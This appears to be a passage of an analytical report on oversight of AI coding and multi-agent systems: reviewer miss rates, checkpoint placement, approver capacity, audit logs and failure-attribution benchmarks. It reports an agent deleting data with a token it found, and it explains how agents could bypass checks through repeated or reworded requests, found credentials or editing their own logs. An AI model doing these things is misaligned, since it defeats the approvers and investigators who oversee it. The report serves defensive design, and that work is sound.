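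Claude Code lists the actions that the reviewer blocked, and the user can open the list and allow a retry. It can't list the misses, which are actions the reviewer should have blocked but allowed, because the reviewer judged them acceptable. The user learns of a miss from the damage. Anthropic finds some misses by monitoring flagged sessions, but this monitoring doesn't cover a company that keeps its data out of such analysis. Such a company can learn its own miss rate only by testing, for example by planting dangerous commands in a copy of its systems, as it could to test human approvers. A vendor's average miss rate can't replace this testing, because the AmPermBench results show that the rate depends strongly on how people phrase their requests.

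Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and the user gets ordinary approval prompts again. It resumes once the user approves the pending action. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last fifty reviews.

Such limits are useful because a persistent agent gets several chances. If *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses one attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts gets through would be

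1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

With *m* at 17 percent, this is 43 percent after three attempts and 84 percent after ten. The true figures are probably lower, because real attempts at the same goal resemble one another and the agent is told not to work around a block, but they still rise with every attempt.

When Claude Code runs unattended, nobody may be available to respond to a prompt. Anthropic's original design ended the session once it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working and nobody gets a prompt. This suits a long overnight job that hits a false alarm, but it also means a person no longer finds out at that point that the agent has tried something dangerous three times. A company that runs agents overnight should use its own program to detect blocked actions and alert the engineer on call.

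Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of those changes. But auto mode does not prompt the engineer to remind her that a change is high-stakes. She has to recognise it in advance, or the company has to write a rule that always sends such commands to a person. These rules match the literal text of a command, so a rule for commands that begin with "git push" misses a push with an extra option between the two words.

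If the company with the duplicate accounts ran its agents this way, it would need such a rule for the database tool's delete command. Otherwise the automated reviewer could approve the deletion without the second engineer seeing a request.

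## Where to place checkpoints

A rule that sends every deletion to the second engineer takes up part of her working day, as does every other request she receives. The company could put a check almost anywhere in the chain, from the first engineer's message to the last tool call, so it needs a way to decide which checks are worth having.

### A test for each checkpoint

A check is worth its place if

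*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*.

Here *p* is the chance that the action at that point is dangerous, and *c* is the chance that the check catches a dangerous action. *L* is the loss avoided by catching it there, including customers' losses. *K* is the cost of running the check once, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay and the trouble of wrongly stopping harmless actions.

Suppose that the company regularly removes duplicate accounts, that one run in ten would erase accounts belonging to separate people, and that each such mistake costs $4,000. An engineer's time costs $1.50 a minute. These figures and those in the table are illustrative.

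| Point in the chain | *p* | *c* | *L* | *p* × *c* × *L* | *K* | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each database query by the search subagent | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $4,000 | $0.20 | $1 | No |
| The handoff of the list to the deletion subagent | 8% | 50% | $4,000 | $160 | $30 | Yes |
| The call that deletes the accounts | 10% | 50% | $4,000 | $200 | $30 | Yes |

The search subagent only reads, so an engineer who approved each query would spend 40 seconds to avoid 20 cents of expected loss. The deletion call is a better checkpoint than the handoff only because I assume that a fifth of the faults appear after the handoff. For example, a customer may place an order through a "surplus" account while the list is waiting.

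A company that can't estimate *p* can instead calculate the error rate at which a review breaks even. At $30 per review and a catch rate of 50 percent, the deletion check pays for itself if more than about one run in 67 is faulty. Most companies could say whether their own error rate is likely to be above or below that.

A checkpoint can pass the test and still leave most of the expected loss. If the second engineer caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, her check would prevent $54 of the $400 expected loss per run. That is more than the check costs, but it leaves $346. A better screen that raised her catch rate to 50 percent would prevent another $146 per run.

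The most dangerous action is not always the best one to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, its impact and the resources a review takes. In a test on public data, ranking by all four left less harm after review than ranking by risk alone, although this result partly reflects assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix. For example, the second engineer might do little good by reviewing a risky change to the database's encryption, because she knows customer records but not encryption.

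### Checking just before an irreversible action

In the example, *L* stays at $4,000 until the tool erases the accounts, then falls to zero unless there is an undo period or a spare copy. *p* tends to rise along the chain because each step can add an error, so the product of *p* and *L* is highest just before the deletion. The catch rate can also be highest there because the exact list exists by then, but only if the labels and dates of birth are still attached to it.

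Irreversible actions are rare enough for people to review. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified almost a million tool calls and judged that only 0.8 percent were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because the model judged each call without seeing the whole run, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

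*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting online services, and found that most pass a model's output to outside services without an explicit human step. The workflow files don't show whether someone reviews the output elsewhere. The study recommends putting human decisions before external actions.

A checkpoint does little if the agent can bypass it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose giving the credential for an irreversible action only to a small program that checks approvals. Before acting, the program verifies that the run passed through the required approval, that the policy is the one in force when the run began, and that the item is identical to the one the approver saw. If someone changes a single account number after the second engineer approves the list, the approval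 no longer counts.

A companion program checks the planned steps in advance and rejects any plan that could bypass the approval. It rejected every faulty plan in a test on artificial workflows. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't compare the design with an approval system in use, and they warn that many coding agents run commands where they can access the user's credentials. An agent that finds such a credential can use it to skip the approval, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file.

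When checking happens this late, an early mistake can spoil hours of work. If each of ten steps goes right 95 percent of the time, about four runs in ten will contain an error by the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checkpoints to minimize the total time a user can expect to spend confirming results, tracing errors back to the last confirmed step and waiting while the agent redoes the work. In an experiment with simulated agents, 48 people took 13.54 percent less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks.

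The model assumes that people recognise an error when they look for it and that the agent can redo any step. This makes it a good guide to avoiding wasted work on a draft or a travel plan, but it can't replace the check before a permanent deletion. The duplicate-accounts company could have someone take a quick look at the matching rule before a long search, and also require a review of the list before the tool erases anything.

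A late check can also miss faults that leave no trace in the final result. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) shows mathematically that controlling the risk visible in an agent's final answer controls the risk from earlier steps only if the answer reflects failures in those steps. For example, a list of 1,200 account numbers looks the same whether the search subagent compared dates of birth or ignored them.

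Some harmful runs show warning signs earlier. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three moments in such a run: the first action that reveals or prepares the harm, the action that crosses the boundary, and the first irreversible effect. At PocketOS, the agent's search for a token was arguably the first sign. An alert then could have given someone more time to respond than the nine seconds the deletion took. But agents also look for tokens for legitimate reasons, so a program should watch for these signs and interrupt a person only when several occur together.

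### What a second check adds

A second check can catch only what the first one missed. If the first check catches a share *c*₁ of dangerous actions, the second is worth its place if

*p* × (1 − *c*₁) × *c*₂ × *L* > *K*₂,

where *c*₂ is its catch rate on the first check's misses and *K*₂ is its cost. It is tempting to use the second check's overall catch rate instead, but this can greatly overstate its value.

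Anthropic's counts from the experiment with planted commands make it possible to calculate the difference.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer alone caught 89.0 percent of the commands, and the two checks together caught 943, or 89.6 percent. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught 90.5 percent. People caught only about 5 percent of the reviewer's misses, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 2 and 11 percent.

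Adding checkers helps little when they share blind spots. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses this kind of checking, in which some wrong items are more likely to pass than others. Suppose half of all dangerous actions fool every checker, and each checker catches 90 percent of the rest. One checker then misses 55 percent of dangerous actions. Two checkers together would miss about 30 percent if their misses were independent, but here they miss just over 50 percent, and adding more checkers cannot bring the rate below 50 percent.

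For the duplicate accounts, an automated reviewer that caught 89 percent of faulty runs would leave $44 of expected loss per run. A person who caught 5 percent of the remainder would avoid about $2 of loss, but her review costs $30. The 89 percent, however, comes from plainly dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues found that when requests were deliberately vague, the same kind of reviewer missed 70 percent of the out-of-bounds actions it checked. At that rate, $280 of expected loss would remain, and a person who caught half of it would avoid $140. Human review is therefore most valuable where the request leaves its limits open and the person can see evidence that the automated reviewer lacks, such as the dates of birth.

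A person who sees only escalated cases might do better than Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among routine prompts. She would have more time for each case and would expect some to be dangerous, and the screen could show why each one needed attention.

The mistakes a human approver can catch depend on which cases reach her. If the automated reviewer escalates only the actions it has blocked, she will never see the dangerous actions it allowed. She can release harmless actions it blocked, but may also release dangerous ones. To catch dangerous actions the reviewer would allow, she needs to see the cases where it is unsure, or every action of a certain type, whatever it decides.

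The monitor that Hossain and colleagues tested has a separate verdict for missing evidence. On 120 dangerous and 120 harmless cases, it gave this verdict eight times, and six of those cases were dangerous. If a person reviewed only those eight cases and caught three-quarters of the dangerous ones, roughly the rate on the study's best screen, the share of all dangerous cases caught would rise from 89 to about 93 percent. Nobody has tested this combination, and in ordinary work far fewer of the unsure cases would be dangerous.

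### Requiring every approval or any one

Two checkers can be arranged so that both must approve or so that either one can. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared these arrangements in organisations that choose between good and bad projects and sometimes misjudge them. A hierarchy, where every level must accept a project, accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones than a polyarchy, where any one unit can accept it.

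Suppose, for illustration, that each approver lets through 40 percent of dangerous requests and 90 percent of harmless ones, and that approvers' mistakes are independent.

| Who has to approve | Dangerous requests that go ahead | Harmless requests that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 40% | 90% |
| Both of two | 16% | 81% |
| Either of two | 64% | 99% |
| Any two of three | 35% | 97% |

Requiring both approvals makes sense for a permanent deletion, since wrongly refusing a request causes only some delay. The two-of-three rule produces fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong refusals than a single approver, but it takes more staff time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines this trade-off, including how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree. If approvers share blind spots, every rule in the table would be less effective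 than it appears.

For an emergency stop, the company should use the opposite rule and let any one person halt a run. The two rules are consistent, because requiring everyone's consent to act already lets each person prevent the action.

A company can also end up with the "either of two" rule by accident. If the second engineer refuses a deletion and the agent can send the same request to another colleague, one careless approver is enough for the deletion to go ahead. The same happens when an agent resubmits a slightly reworded request until someone accepts it. A refusal should therefore stay attached to the task, so that the next approver sees who refused and why.

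### When extra checkers make each one less careful

The calculations so far assume that adding a checker doesn't change how the others behave. The political scientist Sagan (2004) questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

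Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons why adding checks can make a system less safe. A single cause can defeat all the checks at once. People tend to check less thoroughly when they know that others are checking too, which Sagan calls shirking. And when people believe a system has become safer, they may take more risks with it. Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that the large number of reviewers contributed to the error being missed, but the case doesn't prove it.

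The size of the effect matters a lot. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's example, in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaces this with a 15 percent proportional reduction. The table shows the resulting effectiveness of the whole group.

| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
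|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In both models, adding a second guard improves security and adding more eventually reduces it, but security collapses only in Sagan's model. Bunn finds the collapse implausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and he points out that nobody had published data on the strength of the effect. He also notes that extra people can make each other more effective, for example by allowing a rule that nobody handles a critical task alone.

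In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. An earlier version of the paper reports that common failures made the system backfire, while shirking mainly wasted effort and made common failures worse. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it doesn't measure how strong either effect is among people who approve agents' actions.

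Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this either, because it counts separate verdicts on the same commands. Those counts reveal shared blind spots, but not whether approvers relax when they know a model has already checked. Bunn recommended using security exercises to measure how guards perform in groups of different sizes. The duplicate-accounts company could similarly plant errors before and after it adds an automated reviewer, and compare how many the second engineer catches. It could also give the checkers different questions. For example, one person might check the doubtful pairs while another decides whether permanent deletion is necessary, so neither can assume the other has done her job.

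Fourth, Norman adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that hinder their work, for example by propping open a locked door. The programmers who switch off permission checks are a modern example. When a company weighs the drawbacks of a check, it should include the chance that staff will bypass it and lose the protection of other checks too.

### When dangerous actions are rare

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if nearly everything it checks is harmless. The share of actions it blocks is

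*B* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*,

where *f* is its false alarm rate. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to calculate how many items a cheap screening model passes on for a more expensive review.

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The table below applies the error rates Anthropic measured in early 2026 to 100,000 actions.

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are dangerous |
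|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 1% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |

About five in six of the full reviewer's blocks are therefore false alarms, although it wrongly blocks only 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It also misses 17 percent of dangerous actions. If the company sent every block to a person, that person would get 483 requests. With the quick filter alone, the person would get 8,585 requests, including only 10 more dangerous ones.

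The share of blocked actions that are actually dangerous depends much more on the reviewer's false alarms than on its misses. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of dangerous actions instead of 17 percent, the share would fall only from 17 to 15 percent. If its false alarm rate doubled to 0.8 percent, the share would fall to about 9 percent. Claude Code limits how often false alarms interrupt people by returning most blocked actions to the agent instead of asking a person.

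How often actions are dangerous matters just as much. About 68 percent of blocks would be correct if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only about 2 percent would be if one in 10,000 were. As *Jev-LiteMAS* points out, a company can't get this frequency from a test with planted errors, because the tester chose how many to plant, so the company has to measure it in ordinary work.

This is a reason to send people requests from the most dangerous parts of the chain, such as deletions in live systems. The drawback is that nobody will see dangers in the categories the company considered safe. A person could also review a small random sample of the actions that went through. This would catch few dangerous actions in time, but it would show whether the categories are wrong.

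### How much one approver can review

An approver who works eight hours without breaks has 48 seconds for each of 600 requests, or 16 minutes for each of 30. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that limit, some items get no review or all of them get a shallower one.

Forty-eight seconds is enough for the quick decisions that Hossain and colleagues observed, but those decisions let many unsafe requests through. Sixteen minutes leaves time to investigate, and is longer than the average time that programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect.

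Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model review on the assumption that each extra minute catches fewer errors than the last and that some errors escape any review. Suppose people can catch at most 90 percent of dangerous requests, and each minute of review finds about 18 percent of the remaining catchable ones. With these illustrative inputs, 48 seconds of review catches 13 percent and 16 minutes catches 86 percent. If a program picks 30 of the 600 requests for 16-minute reviews, people will catch more dangerous requests than if they spent 48 seconds on each of the 600, as long as the 30 include more than about 15 percent of the dangerous ones. A random selection would include only 5 percent on average, so the program needs some skill at sorting requests, but only a little.

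Skill at sorting may also explain why systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

Even 30 requests are too many if each really takes 16 minutes, because they fill the whole day and leave no slack. In a standard queueing formula that Bartolucci and Vivo use, the average wait is proportional to

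*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up. This factor is 1 when she is busy half the time, 4 at 80 percent and 19 at 95 percent. If reviews take ten minutes on average and vary a lot in length, a request might wait ten minutes for a half-busy reviewer but more than three hours for one who is busy 95 percent of the time. At 100 percent, the queue keeps growing. Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer who wants to limit the total delay will respond to a long queue by checking fewer items, and checking those less thoroughly.

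In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a case where requests also tire the reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity, then lost 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 test actions for review let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64 percent of the actions for review and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through.

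This result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and the test actions were unusually difficult. Real reviewers make mistakes even when they are fresh. The decline among Anthropic's testers over a session is consistent with the simulation, though fatigue may not have caused it. It seems safe to conclude that an extra request may reduce the attention a reviewer gives to the next one, even when she has time for the extra request.

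*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the overloaded state "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any failure reveals it. The company can check for it by comparing the number of requests with the time approvers spend on them. If there are more requests than approvers can properly review, the company has to hire more approvers, slow the agents down or decide openly which actions will go ahead without human review.

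### Small steps that add up to harm

Testing each action separately gives the wrong answer when the harm comes from many small actions. Suppose the deletion subagent erased the 1,200 accounts one call at a time, and each call had a one-in-thirty chance of erasing the wrong person's account, at a loss of $100. An approver who caught half of the mistakes would save an average of $1.67 per call. A check that cost $2 would therefore fail the test every time, and the calls together would still cause the full $4,000 loss.

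A single review of the whole list would cost $30 and, with the same 50 percent chance of catching the problem, avoid $2,000 in losses on average. The company should therefore apply the test to the combined effect of related actions. The database could keep a running total across all agents and pause deletions after, say, 20 accounts in a day. An agent that deletes 19 a day would never trigger the pause, so the company should also set a limit over a longer period.

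Counting doesn't help when the steps differ, as when an agent copied invoice rows into a file and later asked to send them to an auditor. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for such cases. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when they removed its memory of those steps.

The checkpoint can therefore stay just before the irreversible action if the history of the data arrives with the request. This worked less well when a violation depended on how several steps were connected. People then approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, whether they saw a summary of the consequences or a plain log. When parts of the tool record were missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations. An approver at the last step needs a complete record of the earlier steps, including those that seemed too harmless to check.

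## Tracing an outcome back through the chain

An investigator needs the same record after an action that an approver needs before it. Suppose that three months after the deletion, one of the 40 customers writes to ask where her account went. The subagents no longer exist and the engineers remember a routine clean-up, so the company can reconstruct the deletion only from what its software recorded at the time.

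### A full record of one deletion

To make an action traceable, a log must record the requester, the agent that planned the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, and the authority used. It must also record the rules in force at the time and, if a person approved the action, what that person saw on screen. The table shows such a record for the deletion, with invented details where the example gives none. The last column covers the case where the orchestrator keeps only a one-line summary: "Removed 1,200 duplicate accounts, approved by the second engineer."

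| Item | Full record | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | First engineer, 10:02, with the exact words of her request | No |
| Planner | Orchestrator, with its model version and standing instructions | No |
| Evidence the planner had | The search subagent's report: 1,200 account numbers, 40 of them labelled "probable", and the matched pairs | No |
| Instruction passed on | The orchestrator's message of 10:08: delete these 1,200 accounts | No |
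| Executor | Deletion subagent, started by the orchestrator | No |
| Tool call | Database tool, permanent deletion, all 1,200 account numbers | Only the number of accounts |
| Authority used | The agents' shared login, which can delete any customer account | No |
| Rules in force | Version 3 of the approval rule: a second engineer must approve any deletion | No |
| Shown to the approver | The command, the number of accounts and the words "remove duplicate accounts" | No |
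| Approver's decision | Second engineer, approved at 10:31 after 20 seconds | Yes, without the time |
| Result | 1,200 accounts and their order histories erased, with no copy kept | Only that the accounts were removed |

With the full record, an investigator can compare the search report with the orchestrator's instruction and find that the labels disappeared between them. The entry for the approver's screen then confirms that the second engineer never saw the labels. The summary names only her, which makes her an obvious moral crumple zone. It also repeats the original mistake as fact, calling all 1,200 accounts duplicates.

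In *SARC*, a framework for building rules into the software that runs agents, Besanson (2026) warns that summaries of this kind, such as "the agent decided X", no longer distinguish a decision that someone delegated from one the agent took by itself. Besanson therefore requires the orchestrator to attach each subagent's complete log to the step that started it. The logs then form a tree, with the first engineer's request at the root and the search and the deletion on separate branches.

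Even the full record doesn't show how carefully the second engineer looked. Solozobov points out that trace data alone can't distinguish a substantive human override from a ceremonial one, and the same applies to approvals. Twenty seconds for 1,200 accounts suggests a quick glance, but someone who had already checked the list in another program would leave the same entry.

### Measuring how much of the chain a log recovers

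*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure whether a log is good enough for an audit. They want the log to show what happened, in what context, whether the rules were followed, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. They define two measures for responsibility. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the log recovers the whole chain, from the agent that acted back to the original requester. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links recovered per action, counting from the agent that acted and stopping at the first gap.

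If the company's log lists the subagent and the first engineer for the deletion but leaves out the orchestrator, only one link counts.

| Action | True chain | Links | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the search subagent | Orchestrator, first engineer | 2 | 2 |
| Search the accounts | Search subagent, orchestrator, first engineer | 3 | 3 |
| Start the deletion subagent | Orchestrator, first engineer | 2 | 2 |
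| Delete the accounts | Deletion subagent, orchestrator, first engineer | 3 | 1 |

Three of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 75 percent. The average depth is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 2, compared with 2.5 for a perfect log.

Both measures count every action equally, so a log with 99 fully traced searches and one untraced deletion would score 99 percent, even though the deletion is the action most likely to need tracing. A company should calculate the score separately for irreversible actions.

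A perfect score also wouldn't reveal the missing labels, because it covers only names. Nian and colleagues measure missing details with *record fidelity*, the share of the necessary details that the log keeps about each action it covers. They also prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log never records, no auditor can decide from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, an auditor can't check a rule that approvers must see all doubtful matches unless the log stores what was on the screen.

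Nian and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about existing systems. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64 percent of which concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a model, but these findings don't measure attribution completeness. The researchers reason that a project without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the count is uncertain. A later version of the same scanner classified 615 of its 680 raw findings on another project, OpenClaw, as likely false alarms. Nian and colleagues' comparison of earlier research provides more direct evidence. Only two of the approaches protect records against tampering, and none fully covers all five requirements.

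Better logging seems to add little computing time. A program that checks and records each tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes seconds to respond. But the program records which agent made the call more reliably than it records the agents above it, so it would probably score poorly on attribution completeness in a chain with an orchestrator. The program and the scanner come from the same research group, and nobody has used the measures for a complete audit of a deployed system.

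To test what investigators can recover without logs, the group also hid statistical signals in each agent's wording. In runs with four to six agents, the method matched 82 to 87 percent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that stripped out every agent identifier, attribution fell to between 22 and 24 percent. The method can suggest which agent wrote a passage but can't recover the authority the agent used or the rules that applied.

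A log is also less reliable as evidence if someone could have changed it. Nian and colleagues rank logs from those that anyone can edit, to those that only allow additions, to those that link each entry to the previous one with a hash, to those with digital signatures. Signing a log after an incident doesn't prove that nobody changed it earlier. An agent that can write to its own log could remove the evidence of a mistake, so the log, like the backups, should be kept where the agent can't change it.

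### The attribution record in SARC

Nian and colleagues grade a log after the fact, whereas Besanson prescribes what the software must write. For every tool call, SARC stores

*α* = ⟨**P**, *planner*, *executor*, *tool*, *auth*, *C*ₑᵥₐₗ⟩.

**P** is the chain of people and agents from the requester down, *planner* is the agent that chose the action, and *executor* is the agent that made the call. *auth* is the authority that all members of **P** shared at that moment, and *C*ₑᵥₐₗ lists the rules the software checked and their results. For the deletion, **P** would contain the first engineer, the orchestrator and the deletion subagent. *C*ₑᵥₐₗ would list one rule, that deletions need approval, with the result "passed".

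The *auth* entry could have exposed a problem that a shared login hides. If the first engineer had no right to delete customer accounts herself, that right would not have been shared across the chain, and SARC would have stopped the run. SARC also requires the company to declare how approvals combine. By default, everyone with a say must consent, and the company must state explicitly if any one person's consent is enough.

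The six items do not include what the approver saw. SARC stores her decision separately, but a company would have to add the contents of her screen. The company should save the displayed text itself, because a later update to the framework may change how the same request appears.

Besanson has also written a program that compares a log with the declared rules. It checks that the software evaluated each applicable rule at a suitable point, responded as the rule required, and recorded a valid chain of authority. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same result every time. It would have passed the deletion, because the only rule was that a second engineer must approve, and she did. Besanson says explicitly that a system can match its specification without being safe or lawful. The evidence so far comes from a simulated purchasing task with 50 random starting points. This tests whether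 the mechanism works as designed, but not how it performs in a real company.

### Finding the faulty step automatically

A complete log may run to hundreds of steps and take a long time to read. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether a language model could find the cause of a failure from the log instead. They assembled Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents that were trying to answer practical questions. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

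The best automated method in 2025 identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of runs but the responsible step in only 14.2 percent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the agent is easier to identify because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest Who&When scores in this report. Its method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. A model then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected. Finally, it considers whether a correct choice was possible at each suspected step and whether that choice would have made the run succeed.

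In one run, agents had to count the films common to two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the wrong total, five instead of six, appeared at step 19. The table contained the sixth film, *Demon Slayer*, but the agent comparing the rankings left it out. DeFA therefore traced the error to step 16, as the experts had.

With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right agent in 72.3 percent of runs and the right step in 52.7 percent. Deng and colleagues also tested GLM-5.2 with the simplest method from 2025, in which a model reads the whole log at once. That method found the right step in 17.9 percent of runs, so most of the gain seems to come from how DeFA organises the evidence and not from newer models.

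*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) shortens the log before a model reads it. It starts from the final result, follows handoffs and repeated content backwards, and replaces repeated text with references. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA found 69.6 percent of the agents and 46.2 percent of the steps in Who&When. It did much worse on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Its best accuracy there for finding the exact step was 23.6 percent, and only 36 percent of its answers fell within five steps of the right one.

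*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how incomplete logs make failures harder to trace. Its collection, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs and records what each agent received as well as what it produced. An agent that could search the full logs found 65.9 percent of the responsible agents and 30.3 percent of the responsible steps. Without the inputs and the descriptions of the system, these figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. The duplicate accounts example shows why inputs matter, because the deletion subagent's output was an ordinary command and only its input shows that the labels were missing.

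| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Best of 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, Luo and colleagues | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA, Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, 220 runs with full logs | Searching agent, Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA, 1,140 long runs | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash, Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
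| Who&When Pro, 300 runs with planted errors | DeFA, Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The conditions vary between rows. For example, Luo and colleagues told the model the correct answer to each task in Who&When but not in LongRCA. Investigators usually know that something went wrong but may not know what the correct outcome would have been.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

The last row of the table is much higher than the others because of how researchers built Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), they took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. This gives a reliable answer key without the need for experts' judgement. But real failures often involve several small errors, and an inserted error may stand out from the text around it.

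In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to compare the wording of steps within a run. It found 90.9 percent of the planted errors in 6,257 runs, but only 27.1 percent of the decisive steps in TraceElephant, where the failures are natural. The planted runs are short, with about six records each, while TraceElephant runs have about 27 steps. Always choosing the last step is right in about 49 percent of the planted runs and 2 percent of the natural ones.

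When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, its accuracy across all planted runs dropped to 49.0 percent, no better than always choosing the last step. Without testing, a company can't assume that a program trained on other people's agents will work on its own agents.

Methods like these are more useful for producing a shortlist. On another set of 126 natural failures, RecordRoute's first choice was right 37 percent of the time, but its first three choices included the right step 78 percent of the time. These runs averaged only about nine steps, so three choices covered about a third of a typical run. An engineer could still save some reading by starting with those three steps, as long as she keeps going when none of them explains the failure.

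The search also tends to end too soon. *DataTrace* (2026) tested a related task, which was to find the original fault in a chain of data tables. GPT-5, now an older model, was right 88 percent of the time when the fault was one link away and 67 percent when it was three links away. Wrong answers were typically about one link short of the cause. In a chain of agents, an investigator who made a similar error would blame the agent that acted on a bad instruction instead of the one that wrote it.

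### When the fault lies between agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 runs on seven frameworks and described 14 kinds of failure, according to *MASIF* (2026). These include unclear specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) interprets the study as showing that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as the errors of individual models. The list of failure types shows that such faults recur across frameworks, but it doesn't establish how often the harm in real companies starts at a handoff.

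They are also awkward for automated attribution, which usually has to name one agent and one step. For the duplicate accounts, the answer depends on the definition:

- Zhang and colleagues' definition selects the earliest decisive mistake. This would be the search subagent's matching rule, if we count matching by name and address as a mistake. If we think the "probable" labels made its report acceptable, it would be the orchestrator's instruction.
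- Chen and colleagues give more weight to roles. If a later checker had the job of catching the error, they attribute the failure to the step where the checker missed it. With an automated reviewer in the second engineer's place, this could make the reviewer the faulty component.

Chen and colleagues' definition is useful for repairing a checker, but it makes a finding that looks purely causal depend on what the checker was supposed to do. It could also blame a checker that never received the evidence it needed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds to such ambiguity with 289 cases whose expert labels reflect more than one view of the failure. Allowing for several views seems closer to how an investigation should work.

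These tests also limit the possible causes to the agents and other components in the log. No method in the table can trace a failure to the company's not keeping a recoverable copy, or to an approval screen that left out the key fact. A company that relies on automated attribution alone will therefore tend to change an agent's instructions when it may be better to fix the tool or the screen.

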